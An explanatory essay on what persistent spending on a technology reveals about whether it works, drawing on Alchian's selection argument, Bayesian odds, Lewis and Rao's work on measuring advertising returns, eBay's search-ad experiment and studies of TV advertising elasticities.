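# What persistent spending on a technology reveals about whether it works

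## What spending can show in principle

Firms, governments and households often pay for technologies without direct evidence of their effects. A common argument that such a technology works is that customers have paid for it year after year and would have stopped if it did nothing. People reason this way about advertising, management consulting and vitamin supplements, and more recently about artificial intelligence products. Economists have studied advertising with particular care because the budgets are very large and because firms can test online ads by showing them to one random group of people, withholding them from another, and comparing what the two groups buy.

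An episode of the American podcast Freakonomics Radio on digital advertising gave an everyday example of inferring that something works from how much people spend on it. Advertisers in the United States had spent $123 billion on internet ads in the previous year, so "they must be getting a healthy return on their investment". The presenter meant this as a question, but the two guests replied only "uh" and "um".

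A stronger version of the argument starts from the buyer's position. A firm that pays for a tool risks its own money, and its managers have information that outsiders lack, such as sales records, complaints and the daily experience of staff. They can also cancel, so if they renew a contract every year for five years, they have decided five times that the tool is worth having. If they decide badly, competition should eventually cause the firm to shrink or close, because its costs will be higher than those of a rival that does not waste money.

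The economist Armen Alchian made the classic case for that last step, which does not require anyone in the firm to understand what works. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. An onlooker might call them far-sighted, although they were merely lucky. In the same way, firms that make profits survive, whatever their reasoning, and firms that make losses disappear. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that this natural selection helps to justify economists' assumption that firms maximise profit, as *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) recounts. Stephen Enke had argued in 1951 that where firms compete actively, only those close to the best possible policy will last. It seems to follow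 that if the surviving firms in an industry all pay for a tool, the tool is worth its price.

### Capability, effect and return

"Works" can refer to a technology's capability or its effect. Its *capability* is what it can do when people use it well, whether or not anyone profits from it. Its *effect* is the change it causes in an outcome, compared with what would have happened without it. Translation software may be capable of translating a contract perfectly, yet have no effect at a firm that signs no foreign contracts.

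*Return on investment*, or ROI, is the profit that the spending causes, minus its cost, divided by its cost. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, the economists Randall Lewis and Justin Rao (2013) point out that an ad campaign with no effect has an ROI of -100%, since the firm loses everything it spent. A campaign that breaks even has an ROI of 0%. A campaign with an ROI between those figures changes what people buy but still loses money. We therefore can't conclude that a campaign had no effect because it lost money, or that it was profitable because it had an effect.

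Returns can also be average or marginal. The *average return* is the return on all the money spent, and the *marginal return* is the return on the last part of it. Lewis and Rao set out the difference in a small model. Let *c* be what the firm spends on ads per person, *β(c)* the extra sales per person that the ads cause, and *m* the share of each dollar of sales that the firm keeps as gross profit. Then

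ROI = (*β(c)* × *m* − *c*) / *c*

They assume that extra sales rise more and more slowly as spending grows. Net profit then peaks at some level of spending and falls beyond it, but the average return stays positive even when spending is somewhat above that level.

| Total spent | Gross profit caused by all of it | Gross profit caused by the last $1m | Average ROI | Marginal ROI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
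| $1m | $2.0m | $2.0m | +100% | +100% |
| $2m | $3.1m | $1.1m | +55% | +10% |
| $3m | $3.7m | $0.6m | +23% | -40% |
| $4m | $4.0m | $0.3m | 0% | -70% |

This firm makes the most profit when it spends $2 million on ads, clearing $1.1 million after paying for them. If it spends $3 million, it loses 40 cents on every dollar of the last million, but its return on the whole budget is still 23%. A profitable budget therefore doesn't show that the latest increase in it was profitable. Likewise, a loss on the last million doesn't show whether the first two were well spent.

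### How far persistence should move belief

Continued spending is evidence that a technology works. The strength of that evidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the observed spending is if the technology works, divided by how probable it is if the technology does not. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states that the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds. Prior odds are the odds an observer would give before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

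The same arithmetic applies to a medical test, which *Introduction to Bayes' rule odds form* uses as an example. After a positive result, the odds that a patient is sick depend on how common the disease is and on how much more likely sick patients are than healthy ones to test positive. If most healthy people also test positive, a positive result does little to raise the odds that the patient is sick.

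Suppose an observer thinks a tool has a 30% chance of working, which is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose also that buyers keep paying 90% of the time when a tool works and 60% of the time when it does not. These figures are invented for illustration. If buyers keep paying, the observer should multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 4.5 to 7. The estimated chance that the tool works rises from 30% to 39%.

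Now suppose buyers drop bad tools sooner, so a tool that does not work survives only 10% of the time. The ratio becomes 90/10, or 9. The odds move to 27 to 7, and belief rises to 79%.

In both cases, working tools keep their customers 90% of the time, so the difference comes entirely from how often useless tools keep theirs. People who defend the inference tend to argue, correctly, that firms keep paying for something that works, but this strengthens the inference very little. If all working tools kept their customers, and 60% of useless tools still did, belief that the tool works would rise to 42% instead of 39%.

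More buyers can add a good deal of evidence if they judge separately. Ten independent buyers, each providing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the same observer's confidence from 30% to about 96%. If the other nine all followed the first, the ten would provide little more evidence than one. The Overcoming Bias post *Why Do Firms Buy Ads?* suggests that people and firms buy a large share of what they buy because others say it works.

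### How thoroughly markets remove waste

Whether the 60% or the 10% is nearer the truth depends on the market. Competition should push the figure down, but Alchian's account of competition supports a weaker conclusion than people draw from it. In his account, firms survive by making positive profits, not necessarily the highest possible profits, and their survival depends on their whole position relative to their actual rivals. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if the entire field is loafing. A firm with a good product can therefore keep paying for a useless tool for decades. If it would otherwise keep eleven cents of every dollar of sales and spends one of them on the tool, it still keeps ten. If its rivals all pay for the same tool, it isn't even at a disadvantage. Alchian listed "proper" advertising policy among the conventions that firms copy from successful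 firms.

Long survival can also come from luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is level with the other again. After ten years, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. To judge whether a firm's hundred-year survival shows skill, we therefore need to know how many firms started.

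The same caution applies to tools, as the rule for odds shows. Suppose sellers launch 1,000 tools, of which only ten work, in the strict market from the example above. Nine of the ten working tools survive, and so do 99 of the 990 that don't work. A survivor picked at random has about an 8% chance of working, even with a likelihood ratio of 9.

Blume and Easley's review of later theoretical work concludes that Alchian and Friedman's selection argument holds in some economies and fails in others. In a model by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, firms grow by reinvesting what they earn, prices stay fixed and everyone has access to the same technology. Under those assumptions, the firms that maximise profit come to dominate. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner let profits vary by chance and reached the opposite result. A firm that maximises the expected value of its payments to its owners keeps only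 limited reserves, so a run of bad years can bankrupt it, and other policies give it better odds of surviving. Blume and Easley also found that when prices respond to the movement of capital between firms, inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

Data on real producers also fit a partial version of the argument. Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2010) reviews research on why some producers get more out of their labour, machines and materials than others. More productive businesses are more likely to survive in almost every country, period and industry that economists have studied. Yet in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the average gap is more than five to one. Less productive plants do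 not disappear quickly, since a plant's productivity in one year is a good predictor of its productivity in the next.

Customers keep firms alive for reasons other than efficiency, so a firm with loyal customers has room to waste money. *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson, 2012) describes a study of near-identical goods such as cardboard boxes, white bread and sugar. Even for these goods, a shift in demand for a producer's output affected its chances of survival four times as much as an equal shift in its physical productivity.

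How much a firm can waste and still survive depends on how easily its customers can go elsewhere. Ready-mixed concrete is a convenient test because it costs so much to transport that producers compete only with others nearby. Syverson found that in areas with dense construction and many producers close together, the least productive plants were better than the least productive plants in sparser markets, and the gap between best and worst was narrower. Continued spending on a tool is therefore better evidence that the tool works when the firms using it sell near-identical goods in a crowded market than when they are sheltered from competition.

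Advertising budgets look like a case of weak selection. Lewis and Rao compared similar firms in the same industries and found that some spent several times as much on advertising as others. ETrade and TD Ameritrade, two online brokerages with identical reported gross margins, were both in business, yet ETrade spent 12.63% of its revenue on advertising, nearly seven times TD Ameritrade's share. Each firm may have had good reasons that don't appear in its accounts, and Lewis and Rao call the comparison inconclusive. But if the market severely punished advertising mistakes, such differences would probably be smaller.

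Managers could stop buying what doesn't work, without waiting for bankruptcy, if they could measure the results of their purchases. Those results are hard to measure in advertising. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) reports that across 25 large experiments, the typical range of uncertainty around ROI was more than 100 percentage points wide.

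### The break-even effect

Suppose, though, that buyers do know exactly what they are getting. What could an observer then learn from their spending?

An informed buyer pays when the benefit is worth more than the cost. For a technology that either succeeds or fails with each person, the benefit per person is the share of people it succeeds with, multiplied by the profit from each success. Setting that equal to the cost per person and rearranging gives the *break-even effect*, the smallest effect at which the purchase pays for itself:

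break-even effect = cost per person / profit per success

Lewis and Rao give an example with typical figures for a good-quality online display ad. Showing the ad to one person costs half a cent, and each sale it causes brings in $30 of profit. Dividing $0.005 by $30 gives 1 in 6,000, so the ad pays for itself if it causes one sale for every 6,000 people who see it.

For a shop that sells many products at different prices, the same calculation works with the profit margin instead of a fixed profit per sale. The representative campaign in Lewis and Rao's data cost 14 cents per person, and they assume that the retailer keeps half of each dollar of sales as gross profit. The campaign must therefore cause 28 cents of extra sales per person to break even. The average person spent $7 with the retailer over the period, so the ads need to raise sales by 4%.

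Each ad costs little, but total spending across an economy is large. Lewis and Rao put American advertising revenue at about $173 billion a year, or roughly $500 per person. For advertisers as a group to break even, ads would have to generate around $1.50 of profit per person per day, which means $3,500 to $5,500 of extra sales per household per year. If all those advertisers were well informed, their spending would prove that advertising has a very large effect, but Lewis and Rao treat that effect as an open question.

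Tools for workers must also have a minimum effect to break even. If a software subscription costs $200 a month and the employee using it costs the firm $10,000 a month (both figures are invented), the software has to save 2% of the employee's time, or a little under ten minutes of an eight-hour day. This assumes the firm can put the saved minutes to use. The true threshold will usually be higher than an outsider would calculate from the subscription alone. If the employee also spends five hours a month correcting the software's mistakes, that time costs the firm about another $310, and the software must save roughly 5% of the employee's time to break even.

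Even perfectly informed spending proves only that the benefit to the buyer exceeds the price, not that the benefit is large. The half-cent ad might convert nobody, one viewer in 5,000, or one in 500. A purchase by an informed firm rules out the first possibility. But such a firm would buy the ad in either of the other two cases, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and an observer who was unsure which was true is as unsure as before. Similarly, informed buyers would pay $200 a month for a tool whether it saved 3% of a worker's time or 30%.

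A low price can indicate a small effect when buyers compete for something scarce. Ad space on a popular website is limited, so if each ad were worth ten times its price, advertisers would bid the price up. The president of comScore, a company that measures online audiences, had reported a 300% improvement among people exposed to advertising. Lewis and Rao reply that if ads were that powerful, their prices should be at least ten times higher. Software is different because a seller can supply another copy at little cost, and competition may push the price far below what the product is worth to its users. A low price for software is therefore a poor guide to whether its effect is large or small.

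The more informed firms pay for a tool, the more time it must save them. If they paid $5,000 a month for a tool to assist the same $10,000-a-month employee, it would have to save at least half of the employee's time. Similarly, if the seller of the $200 subscription raised the price to $2,000 and kept its informed customers, an observer could increase the minimum estimate of time saved from 2% to 20%.

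Price also affects how much a firm loses by buying a useless tool. If an employee costs $10,000 a month, a tool priced at $200 a month per employee adds 2% to that cost, which a reasonably profitable firm can absorb indefinitely. A tool priced at $5,000 adds 50%, which gives managers a strong reason to investigate. If they don't, competitors can exploit the firm's higher costs.

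## Why buyers often cannot tell whether it works

A manager who wants to cut useless purchases has to know what would have happened without them. This is hard to find out in advertising. Customers' spending varies so much that the variation can hide an effect large enough to pay for the ads. Firms also aim their ads at people who were likely to buy anyway, so simply comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't will overstate how many sales the ad caused.

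### How noise hides a profitable campaign

A firm can avoid crediting ads with purchases people already intended to make by running a randomised test of the kind described earlier, called a *holdout experiment*. Lewis and Rao calculated how much a retailer could learn from such a test of their representative campaign, which they built from the median figures of 19 experiments with large American retailers.

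The campaign costs 14 cents per person, so to earn a 25% return over its two weeks it must bring in 17.5 cents of gross profit per person. At the retailer's 50% margin, that takes 35 cents of extra sales, a 5% rise on the average of $7.

A 5% rise in average spending of $7 is only 35 cents, which is hard for the retailer to detect because spending varies so much from person to person. Hardly anyone spends close to $7, because people buy from a given shop infrequently and spend many times the average when they do. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual amounts spread around the average, is $75.

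Averaging over many people reduces this noise. If each group contains *N* people and individual sales have a standard deviation of *σ*, the typical gap that chance alone would open between the two averages is

standard error = *σ* × √(2/*N*)

The *t-statistic* compares the measured difference in sales, *Δ*, with that gap:

*t* = *Δ* / (*σ* × √(2/*N*)) = √(*N*/2) × (*Δ*/*σ*)

With 2 million people, half in each group, the standard error is $75 × √(2/1,000,000), or 10.6 cents. The ads' true effect of 35 cents is 3.30 times as large, so the expected t-statistic is 3.30. Researchers commonly conclude that ads raised sales if the t-statistic exceeds 1.65, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time if the ads were useless. By that standard, the retailer would detect the effect about 95% of the time.

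With 200,000 people, the standard error rises to 33.5 cents and the expected t-statistic falls to 1.04. Lewis and Rao calculate that the retailer would fail to find any effect 74% of the time, even though the campaign was earning a healthy profit.

They also calculate the campaign's *R-squared*, the share of all the variation in sales that the ads account for. For two equal groups,

*R*² = ¼ × (*Δ*/*σ*)² = ¼ × ($0.35/$75)² = 0.0000054

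The ads therefore account for about five millionths of the variation in what customers spend.

Even the experiment with 2 million people mainly shows that the ads raised sales. If the retailer's estimate happened to be exactly right, at 35 cents, the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data) would still run from 14 to 56 cents. That is an ROI of anywhere from -49% to +99%, so the retailer can't tell whether it should buy the ads again.

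The same formula gives the size of experiment a firm would need to tell two possible returns apart. The table applies it to the representative campaign, using Lewis and Rao's standard for a reliable test, an expected t-statistic of 3.

| Question | Returns to tell apart | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the ads do anything? | -100% and 0% | 2.6 million |
| Did they break even or make a huge profit? | 0% and 50% | 10 million |
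| Did they break even or make a large profit? | 0% and 25% | 41 million |
| Did they break even or make a good profit? | 0% and 10% | 258 million |
| Did they break even or make a modest profit? | 0% and 5% | 1 billion |

A test needs four times as many people when the gap between the two returns it is trying to distinguish is halved. Distinguishing a 10% return from breaking even would require a test that included most of the US population.

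### What 25 real experiments could detect

Lewis and Rao's experiments had unusually good data. They covered $2.8 million of online display ads that large retailers and financial firms ran in partnership with Yahoo. The median campaign reached more than a million people, and the researchers could link the ads each person saw to what that person bought, online or in shops.

Only ten of the 25 experiments were large enough to reliably show that break-even ads had any effect, according to a World Bank blog post. Only three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from break-even, and none could distinguish a 10% return. To do that, the most precise experiment would have had to be seven times larger, the median retail experiment 61 times larger, and the median experiment for financial firms 1,241 times larger. Most people who see a brokerage's ad never open an account, but the few who do are worth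 about $1,000 each, so a handful of customers can change the result.

The median confidence interval for ROI is more than 100 percentage points wide. If it were centred on break-even, it would include both a 50% loss and a 50% profit. These are returns over about two weeks, and firms judge most investments by much smaller differences. Lewis and Rao calculate that testing for a return of 5% a year would be 676 times harder than testing for 5% over two weeks.

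Firms have several ways to improve these tests, but Lewis and Rao found that none of them solves the problem:

- **Counting sales for longer.** The effect of an ad usually fades while the noise continues. If the effect in the next week is less than half the average of the weeks so far, including that week makes the test weaker. If an ad raises sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, the third week is worth adding only if the effect is still above 1.75%.
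- **Adjusting for past purchases.** What customers bought before is the best predictor of what they will buy next. Even if a firm can predict half the variation in sales this way, the standard error falls by only 29%, which is as good as doubling the number of people in the test.
- **Repeating the experiment.** Some firms could learn the average return on all their advertising from a series of $500,000 experiments. They would still learn little about any single campaign, and Lewis and Rao saw few signs that firms were willing to make such a commitment.

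Buying a bigger audience also has limits. Lewis and Rao imagined a broadcaster showing an ad to a random half of viewers of the Super Bowl, the most-watched event on American television, and asked which firms could both afford the ad and measure its return. A firm would need annual revenue of about $2.1 billion to afford it. To tell a 10% return from none, a firm that keeps half of each dollar of sales would also need revenue below about $3.5 billion, because noise would hide the difference in a larger firm. For a 5% return the ceiling is $1.7 billion, so no firm with that margin could both afford the ad and detect a return that small.

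Delayed effects are even harder to measure. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, a person writing as one of the paper's authors explained that noise builds up for as long as the firm keeps counting. People who saw the ad also talk to people who did not, which blurs the difference between the groups. It is therefore almost impossible to refute an advertiser who believes that a campaign will pay off in two years.

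Lewis and Rao infer that there is little "selective pressure" on advertising budgets. A firm that spends too much or too little gets no clear warning. In the odds calculation above, weak feedback raises the chance that buyers keep paying for something that doesn't work, perhaps from the 10% in the second example towards the 60% in the first. Their continued spending is then weaker evidence that it works.

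Lewis and Rao note that their results may not apply to small firms, new products or television ads that ask viewers to order immediately. A profitable campaign raises a small firm's sales by a larger percentage, which makes the effect easier to see. But the results apply directly to large advertisers using standard formats, who account for the vast majority of advertising spending.

### Whether other purchases are as hard to judge

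In the Overcoming Bias post mentioned earlier, the economist Robin Hanson guesses that buyers often rely on what others say because they lack the data to prove them wrong. He did not measure this. Lewis and Rao give the idea some support in management consulting, where the first randomised trial found a positive effect but the researchers had difficulty estimating the return precisely.

Firms probably know more about their advertising than about most other decisions. According to Empiricrafting's *The fruit fly of organizational decision-making*, a blog post by an academic who teaches business research, firms experiment with advertising more than with any other decision because they can vary it cheaply and continuously. Experimenting with prices is harder because customers object to paying different amounts, and firms have to design a product before they can test it on the market. If large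 firms with a million test subjects can't measure the return on their ads, a firm that changes its management software once a decade will struggle to measure the return on the new software.

However, a purchase that costs more per person must have a larger effect to pay for itself, and larger effects are easier to see. A firm that spends 14 cents per customer is looking for a change of a few percent in a very erratic figure, while a firm that doubles its wage bill is looking for a much larger one.

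Noise can also hide the benefits of good technologies. The World Bank post suggests that many firms fail to adopt modern management practices because they can't tell whether those practices work, even if the returns are extremely high. If so, observers should be as careful about dismissing a technology because few firms buy it as about trusting one because many do.

### How selection bias makes useless ads look profitable

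Noise leaves an honest firm unsure whether a technology works, but *selection bias* can leave it confident and wrong. This error arises when the people who get a technology already differed from those who don't. Collecting more data doesn't help, because comparing 100 million people is as biased as making the same comparison with one million.

Lewis and Rao illustrate the size of the selection effect with the half-cent ad described above, which breaks even if it causes one sale for every 6,000 viewers. They suppose that the people the firm targets have a "10% higher baseline purchase probability" than everyone else, and conclude that the selection effect is 600 times the true effect (0.10 / (1/6,000) = 600). This requires a gap of ten percentage points, as when 20% of the targeted people would have bought without the ad, compared with 10% of the others. That gap is large for most products,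 though Lewis and Rao call it a very modest degree of targeting.

A smaller gap would still ruin the comparison. Suppose 1% of ordinary people would buy the product without seeing the ad, and 1.1% of the targeted people would. The targeted group is 10% more likely to buy, a gap of only 0.1 percentage points. The difference due to selection is still six times the break-even effect, instead of 600 times.

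Now suppose the ad does nothing. The firm shows it to 1,000 targeted people at a cost of $5, and 11 of them buy. Among 1,000 people who did not see the ad, ten buy. The firm credits the ad with one extra sale and $30 of profit, and calculates a return of 500%, when the true return is -100%. A manager who saw such figures every month would have good reason to renew the budget, and might well increase it.

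Real firms have measured ads this way. The president of comScore, whose reported 300% improvement appeared earlier, called the method "straightforward" in *Harvard Business Review*. comScore identified who had seen an ad and compared their online purchases with those of people who had not.

Analysts can try to correct for the differences between the groups by adjusting for factors such as age, income and past purchases. Lewis and Rao doubt that this can work for typical ads, because the true effect is so small. The ads in a very successful campaign account for 0.0000054 of the variation in sales. If the analyst overlooks a habit that accounts for even 0.0001 of the variation and also affects who sees the ads, the error is far larger than the effect. They contrast this with research on how schooling affects wages, where the bias is typically about an eighth of the effect.

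### eBay switches off its search ads

The online marketplace eBay, a large and sophisticated advertiser, discovered that such measures could be badly misleading. It was spending heavily on paid search, in which an advertiser pays a search engine for each click on a link placed at the top of the results. The search engine lists other pages below the paid links for free.

Some of eBay's ads appeared when people searched for its own name, as in "eBay shoes". Someone who searches for "eBay" is probably on the way there already, but the ads did very well by the usual measures because many people clicked on them and each click was cheap.

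In spring 2012, eBay stopped buying these *brand-keyword* ads on Microsoft's search engine for several weeks but kept buying them on Google. The *Supplement to “Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness”* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports that total clicks from Microsoft's search engine to eBay were 5.6% lower after the ads stopped. That figure is not adjusted for seasonal changes, so the researchers used clicks from Google to account for them. Most of the people who would have clicked on the paid link clicked on eBay's free link instead. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) concluded that the ads had no measurable short-term benefit.

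eBay then gave up the ads, which had cost it more than $50 million a year, according to Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*. No competitors were advertising on searches for eBay's name at the time, so it had no need to defend its place at the top of the page. Most other firms in the same position went on buying such ads.

Rao and Simonov also cite figures for many brands on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. When no competitor advertises, placing an ad on a search for a firm's own name raises the probability of a click through to the firm by 0.014. A naive measure puts the gain at 0.4, nearly 29 times as much. A firm that paid for 40 clicks in every 100 searches would therefore gain only about 1.4 extra visits. If each click cost 10 cents, the firm would believe it was paying 10 cents per visitor, when each additional visitor actually cost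 nearly $3.

Searches for the company's own name are an extreme case, so eBay also tested ads on searches that did not include its name, such as searches for a type of product. It stopped these ads in randomly chosen areas and compared sales there with sales in areas where they continued. It had to randomise by area because search engines did not let advertisers assign individual users to groups.

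Blake and colleagues found that the ads did lead new and infrequent users to buy more. But most of the money was spent on frequent users, whose purchases the ads did not change, and the average return was negative. Suppose, hypothetically, that eBay spent $80 of every $100 on ads to frequent users and gained nothing, while the other $20 went to ads for new and infrequent users and brought in $30 of profit before ad costs. eBay would earn 50% on the second group of ads but lose 70% on the whole budget.

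The ads changed some people's behaviour but were unprofitable, so an observer who took the large and continuing budget as a sign of profit would have been wrong.

Without an experiment, eBay would have greatly overestimated the returns on its search ads. People click on search ads when they already want to buy something, so a firm that pays by the click spends more when its sales would be high anyway. An analyst who sees spending and sales rise together will attribute the sales to the spending. Blake and colleagues found that the true returns were a fraction of such non-experimental estimates. Lewis and Rao, discussing a 2013 draft of the study, note that a full set of statistical controls did not fix the problem.

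Even this test, which involved tens of millions of dollars of advertising, left a wide margin of error in that draft. The estimated return on the non-brand ads was -68%, but the confidence interval reached +16%, so the researchers could not rule out a profit. In the final version, they concluded more firmly that average returns were negative.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias who appears to work in marketing objected that advertisers always test their campaigns by running them in some cities and comparing sales with those in similar cities. In the eBay draft, the company used a more careful version of that method on a much larger scale than most advertisers can afford, and its first analysis still had an interval more than 100 percentage points wide. A comparison of a few cities will therefore seldom show whether a campaign made money.

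### How far other estimates miss

eBay's analysts might simply have used poor methods or poor data. Facebook offers a better test of whether statistical adjustment can replace an experiment, because the company holds detailed records of what its users do. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, took 15 American advertising experiments on Facebook, with 500 million observations of users. Each experiment gave them a reliable estimate of the ads' effect. They then estimated the effect again with methods that do not rely on a random control group, and compared the answers.

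The adjusted estimates did not reliably match the experimental ones. *Leveraging Large-Scale Granular Single-Source Data for TV Advertising* (Hsieh, Du and Lu, 2026) summarises this work and a 2023 follow-up, and reports that neither extensive controls nor more flexible algorithms removed the bias. Facebook's method of choosing audiences helps explain why. Its system favours users it predicts are likely to click or buy, and it updates those predictions continuously. To remove the bias, an analyst would need to reproduce almost perfectly the information about people's intentions that the system uses.

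Television ads are hard to test for a different reason. A network broadcasts the same ad to everyone watching and can't easily withhold it from random households. The McCombs School of Business's *Do TV Ads Work?* describes a study by Hsieh and colleagues of a major food delivery platform that was running about 700 broadcast ads a week. They used internet-connected LG televisions to record what 1.4 million American households watched, second by second, over four and a half months in 2020 and 2021, and matched those records to the households' daily orders.

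Households that saw more of the ads may have ordered more food for other reasons. The platform chose programmes whose viewers were already likely to order, for example, and people who spend the evening watching television may be less inclined to cook. To separate these other reasons from the effect of the ads, the researchers used the timing of ads within each programme. An advertiser chooses the programme, but the network chooses when the ad appears within it, in a rotation that is close to random.

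Suppose a household watches only the middle third of a programme, which usually contains 40% of the advertising slots. The household has a 40% chance of seeing a given ad. The researchers record +0.6 (1 minus 0.4) if the ad runs in that third and -0.4 (0 minus 0.4) if it runs at another time. These differences come from the network's scheduling, not the household's interest in the product, so the researchers can use them to estimate what the ads caused.

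The results are *elasticities*, the percentage rise in purchases for each 1% rise in advertising. The correction lowered the elasticity over 30 days from 0.222 to 0.143, so the uncorrected estimate was 55% too high. It lowered the elasticity on the day of the ad from 0.072 to 0.045.

The study was not a randomised experiment, so the correction assumes that networks schedule ads without regard to the advertiser and that viewers don't skip this platform's ads more than other ads. The researchers found support for both assumptions in their data. The corrected effect is clearly above zero, so the ads did work in the sense of causing orders.

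An error of 55% is small compared with the 29-fold error for brand searches, but it can reverse a decision. If a firm believed that each dollar of advertising brought in $1.40 of gross profit, and that estimate was 55% too high, the true figure would be about 90 cents. The firm would be losing about 10% on advertising it thought was earning 40%.

Many advertisers judge their ads by clicks or other measures that are available sooner than profit. Lewis, Rao and Reiley warn in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* that relying on such intermediate measures leads to poor spending decisions. Clicks can overstate an ad's effect, because people who click may not buy and, as the eBay case shows, might have visited the site anyway. They can also understate it, because some people see an ad, ignore the link and buy the product later.

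### When measurement is easy

Firms can still sometimes measure the effect of what they buy. *Does Retail Advertising Work?* (Lewis and Reiley, 2008) reports a randomised experiment that Yahoo ran with a major retailer. The study matched more than a million customers to their purchases online and in shops, and found that the ads raised sales by a statistically significant and commercially important amount. The effect lasted for weeks.

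A purchase is easiest to judge when its effect is large compared with the ordinary variation in the outcome, because the test then needs fewer people. The formula for the t-statistic implies that doubling this ratio cuts the number needed to a quarter. In Lewis and Rao's data, one of the most informative experiments tested a campaign that spent 39 cents per person, far more than most of the others. A more expensive campaign needs a bigger effect to break even, so success is easier to tell from failure.

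Effects are also easier to detect when the outcome is frequent. Lewis and Rao estimate that the average American buys a new car every five to ten years, which makes the standard deviation of a carmaker's monthly sales per person about 20 times the average. For the retailers in their experiments, the ratio was about ten. A carmaker would need roughly four times as many people in an experiment as such a retailer to detect the same percentage change in sales.

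Cheap randomisation makes it practical to collect enough data. Advertisers used to pay for a second set of ads, often for a charity, to identify which people in the control group would have seen the real ad. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2015) describes a cheaper and more precise way to run experiments. The ad system records each time it would have shown the ad to someone in the control group, and shows that person the next ad in line instead. Lewis and Rao calculate that free control ads could double the size of an experiment at no extra cost. That would help firms learn whether their ads do anything, but it would seldom be enough to distinguish a good return from a poor one.

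Some tools for workers meet all these conditions. Suppose a call centre's calls average ten minutes, with a standard deviation of eight, and new software shortens them by one minute. If the centre uses the software on a random half of its calls, the formula gives an expected t-statistic of 3 after about 2,300 calls, which a busy centre might handle in a day. If the centre renews the software after such a test, its decision is good evidence that the software saves time. A large retailer that renews its advertising budget has rarely been able to run such a clear test.

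## What large studies of advertising returns found

A single advertiser can rarely measure its own returns precisely. Researchers can partly overcome this by applying one method to hundreds or thousands of advertisers. The random errors in individual estimates largely cancel out, so the typical return is easier to estimate than any one firm's.

### Television advertising for 288 brands

In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman estimated the returns on television advertising for 288 American brands of packaged goods, such as soft drinks and yoghurt. They began with the 500 best-selling brands in a large set of shop records and kept those they could match to data on TV ads. The sales figures came from 12,671 shops and covered 2010 to 2014. They reported every estimate, whether or not it showed that the ads worked.

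As in the food delivery study, they measured the effect of ads as an elasticity. Someone who sees an ad this week may buy the product next month, so they gave each brand a *stock* of advertising. This counts the current week's ads in full, the previous week's at 90%, those of the week before at 81%, and so on back for a year. In simplified form, their model is

log(sales) = *β* × log(1 + stock) + adjustments

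where *β* is approximately the elasticity.

Brands advertise more where and when they expect to sell more, which would normally bias estimates of how advertising affects sales. But the way firms buy television ads makes precise targeting difficult. Firms buy as much as 80% of the ads well in advance, often through agencies that buy in bulk and divide the slots among clients. A brand that wants more ads later must choose from the remaining slots, at prices that vary from place to place. Sometimes it has to take a slot it doesn't want to get one it does. A soup brand might therefore advertise heavily in Denver one week and in Phoenix the next, for reasons unrelated to the demand for soup.

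To isolate this near-random variation, Shapiro and colleagues adjusted for things advertisers can plan around. The median elasticity was 0.030 without these adjustments. It fell to 0.022 after adjusting for lasting differences between shops, to 0.015 after also adjusting for the seasons, and to 0.014, the main result, after also adjusting for national changes from month to month. The last step made little difference, which suggests that firms were not targeting their ads in subtler ways.

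They checked this at the borders between local television markets. An advertiser can't buy ads for only part of a market, so it chooses them to suit the whole market. Neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a border can therefore receive different amounts of advertising even when their demand is changing in the same way. If firms had been targeting local demand in ways the main method missed, comparing these counties should have given a different answer. The median elasticity was 0.0136, almost the same as with the main method.

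An elasticity of 0.014 means that a 1% rise in advertising raises sales by 0.014%, so doubling advertising would raise sales by about 1%. Two-thirds of the 288 estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Noise does not explain why the typical estimate was so small, because the median was even lower, at 0.0085, among the 157 brands with the most precise estimates.

### From elasticity to profit

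Whether an elasticity of 0.014 makes advertising profitable depends on what the ads cost. The median brand in the study had sales of $341 million a year, and the median television budget was $10.5 million. For a brand with those sales and that budget, 1% more advertising costs $105,000 and adds about $48,000 of sales. If the manufacturer keeps 30% of those sales as profit, it earns back about $14,000 and loses 86% of the extra spending.

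The same arithmetic gives the elasticity at which the last 1% of advertising would pay for itself:

break-even elasticity = (advertising / sales) / profit margin

For this brand it is about 0.10, seven times the median estimate.

Shapiro and colleagues calculated two returns for each brand's advertising. For the marginal return, they estimated how much profit the brand would have lost by dropping one week's ads and keeping the rest. For the average return, they compared the brand's whole advertising schedule with no advertising at all. They did not know the manufacturers' margins, so they tried a range of plausible ones.

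| Profit margin | Median ROI, one week's ads | Brands with a positive ROI, one week's ads | Median ROI, whole schedule | Brands with a positive ROI, whole schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | -92% | 8% | -72% | 24% |
| 30% | -88% | 12% | -57% | 34% |
| 40% | -84% | 17% | -43% | 40% |

The whole schedule does better than a single week because early advertising raises sales more than later advertising. In the model, each doubling of the stock adds the same percentage to sales, so going from 10 units to 20 helps about as much as going from 200 to 400, at a twentieth of the cost.

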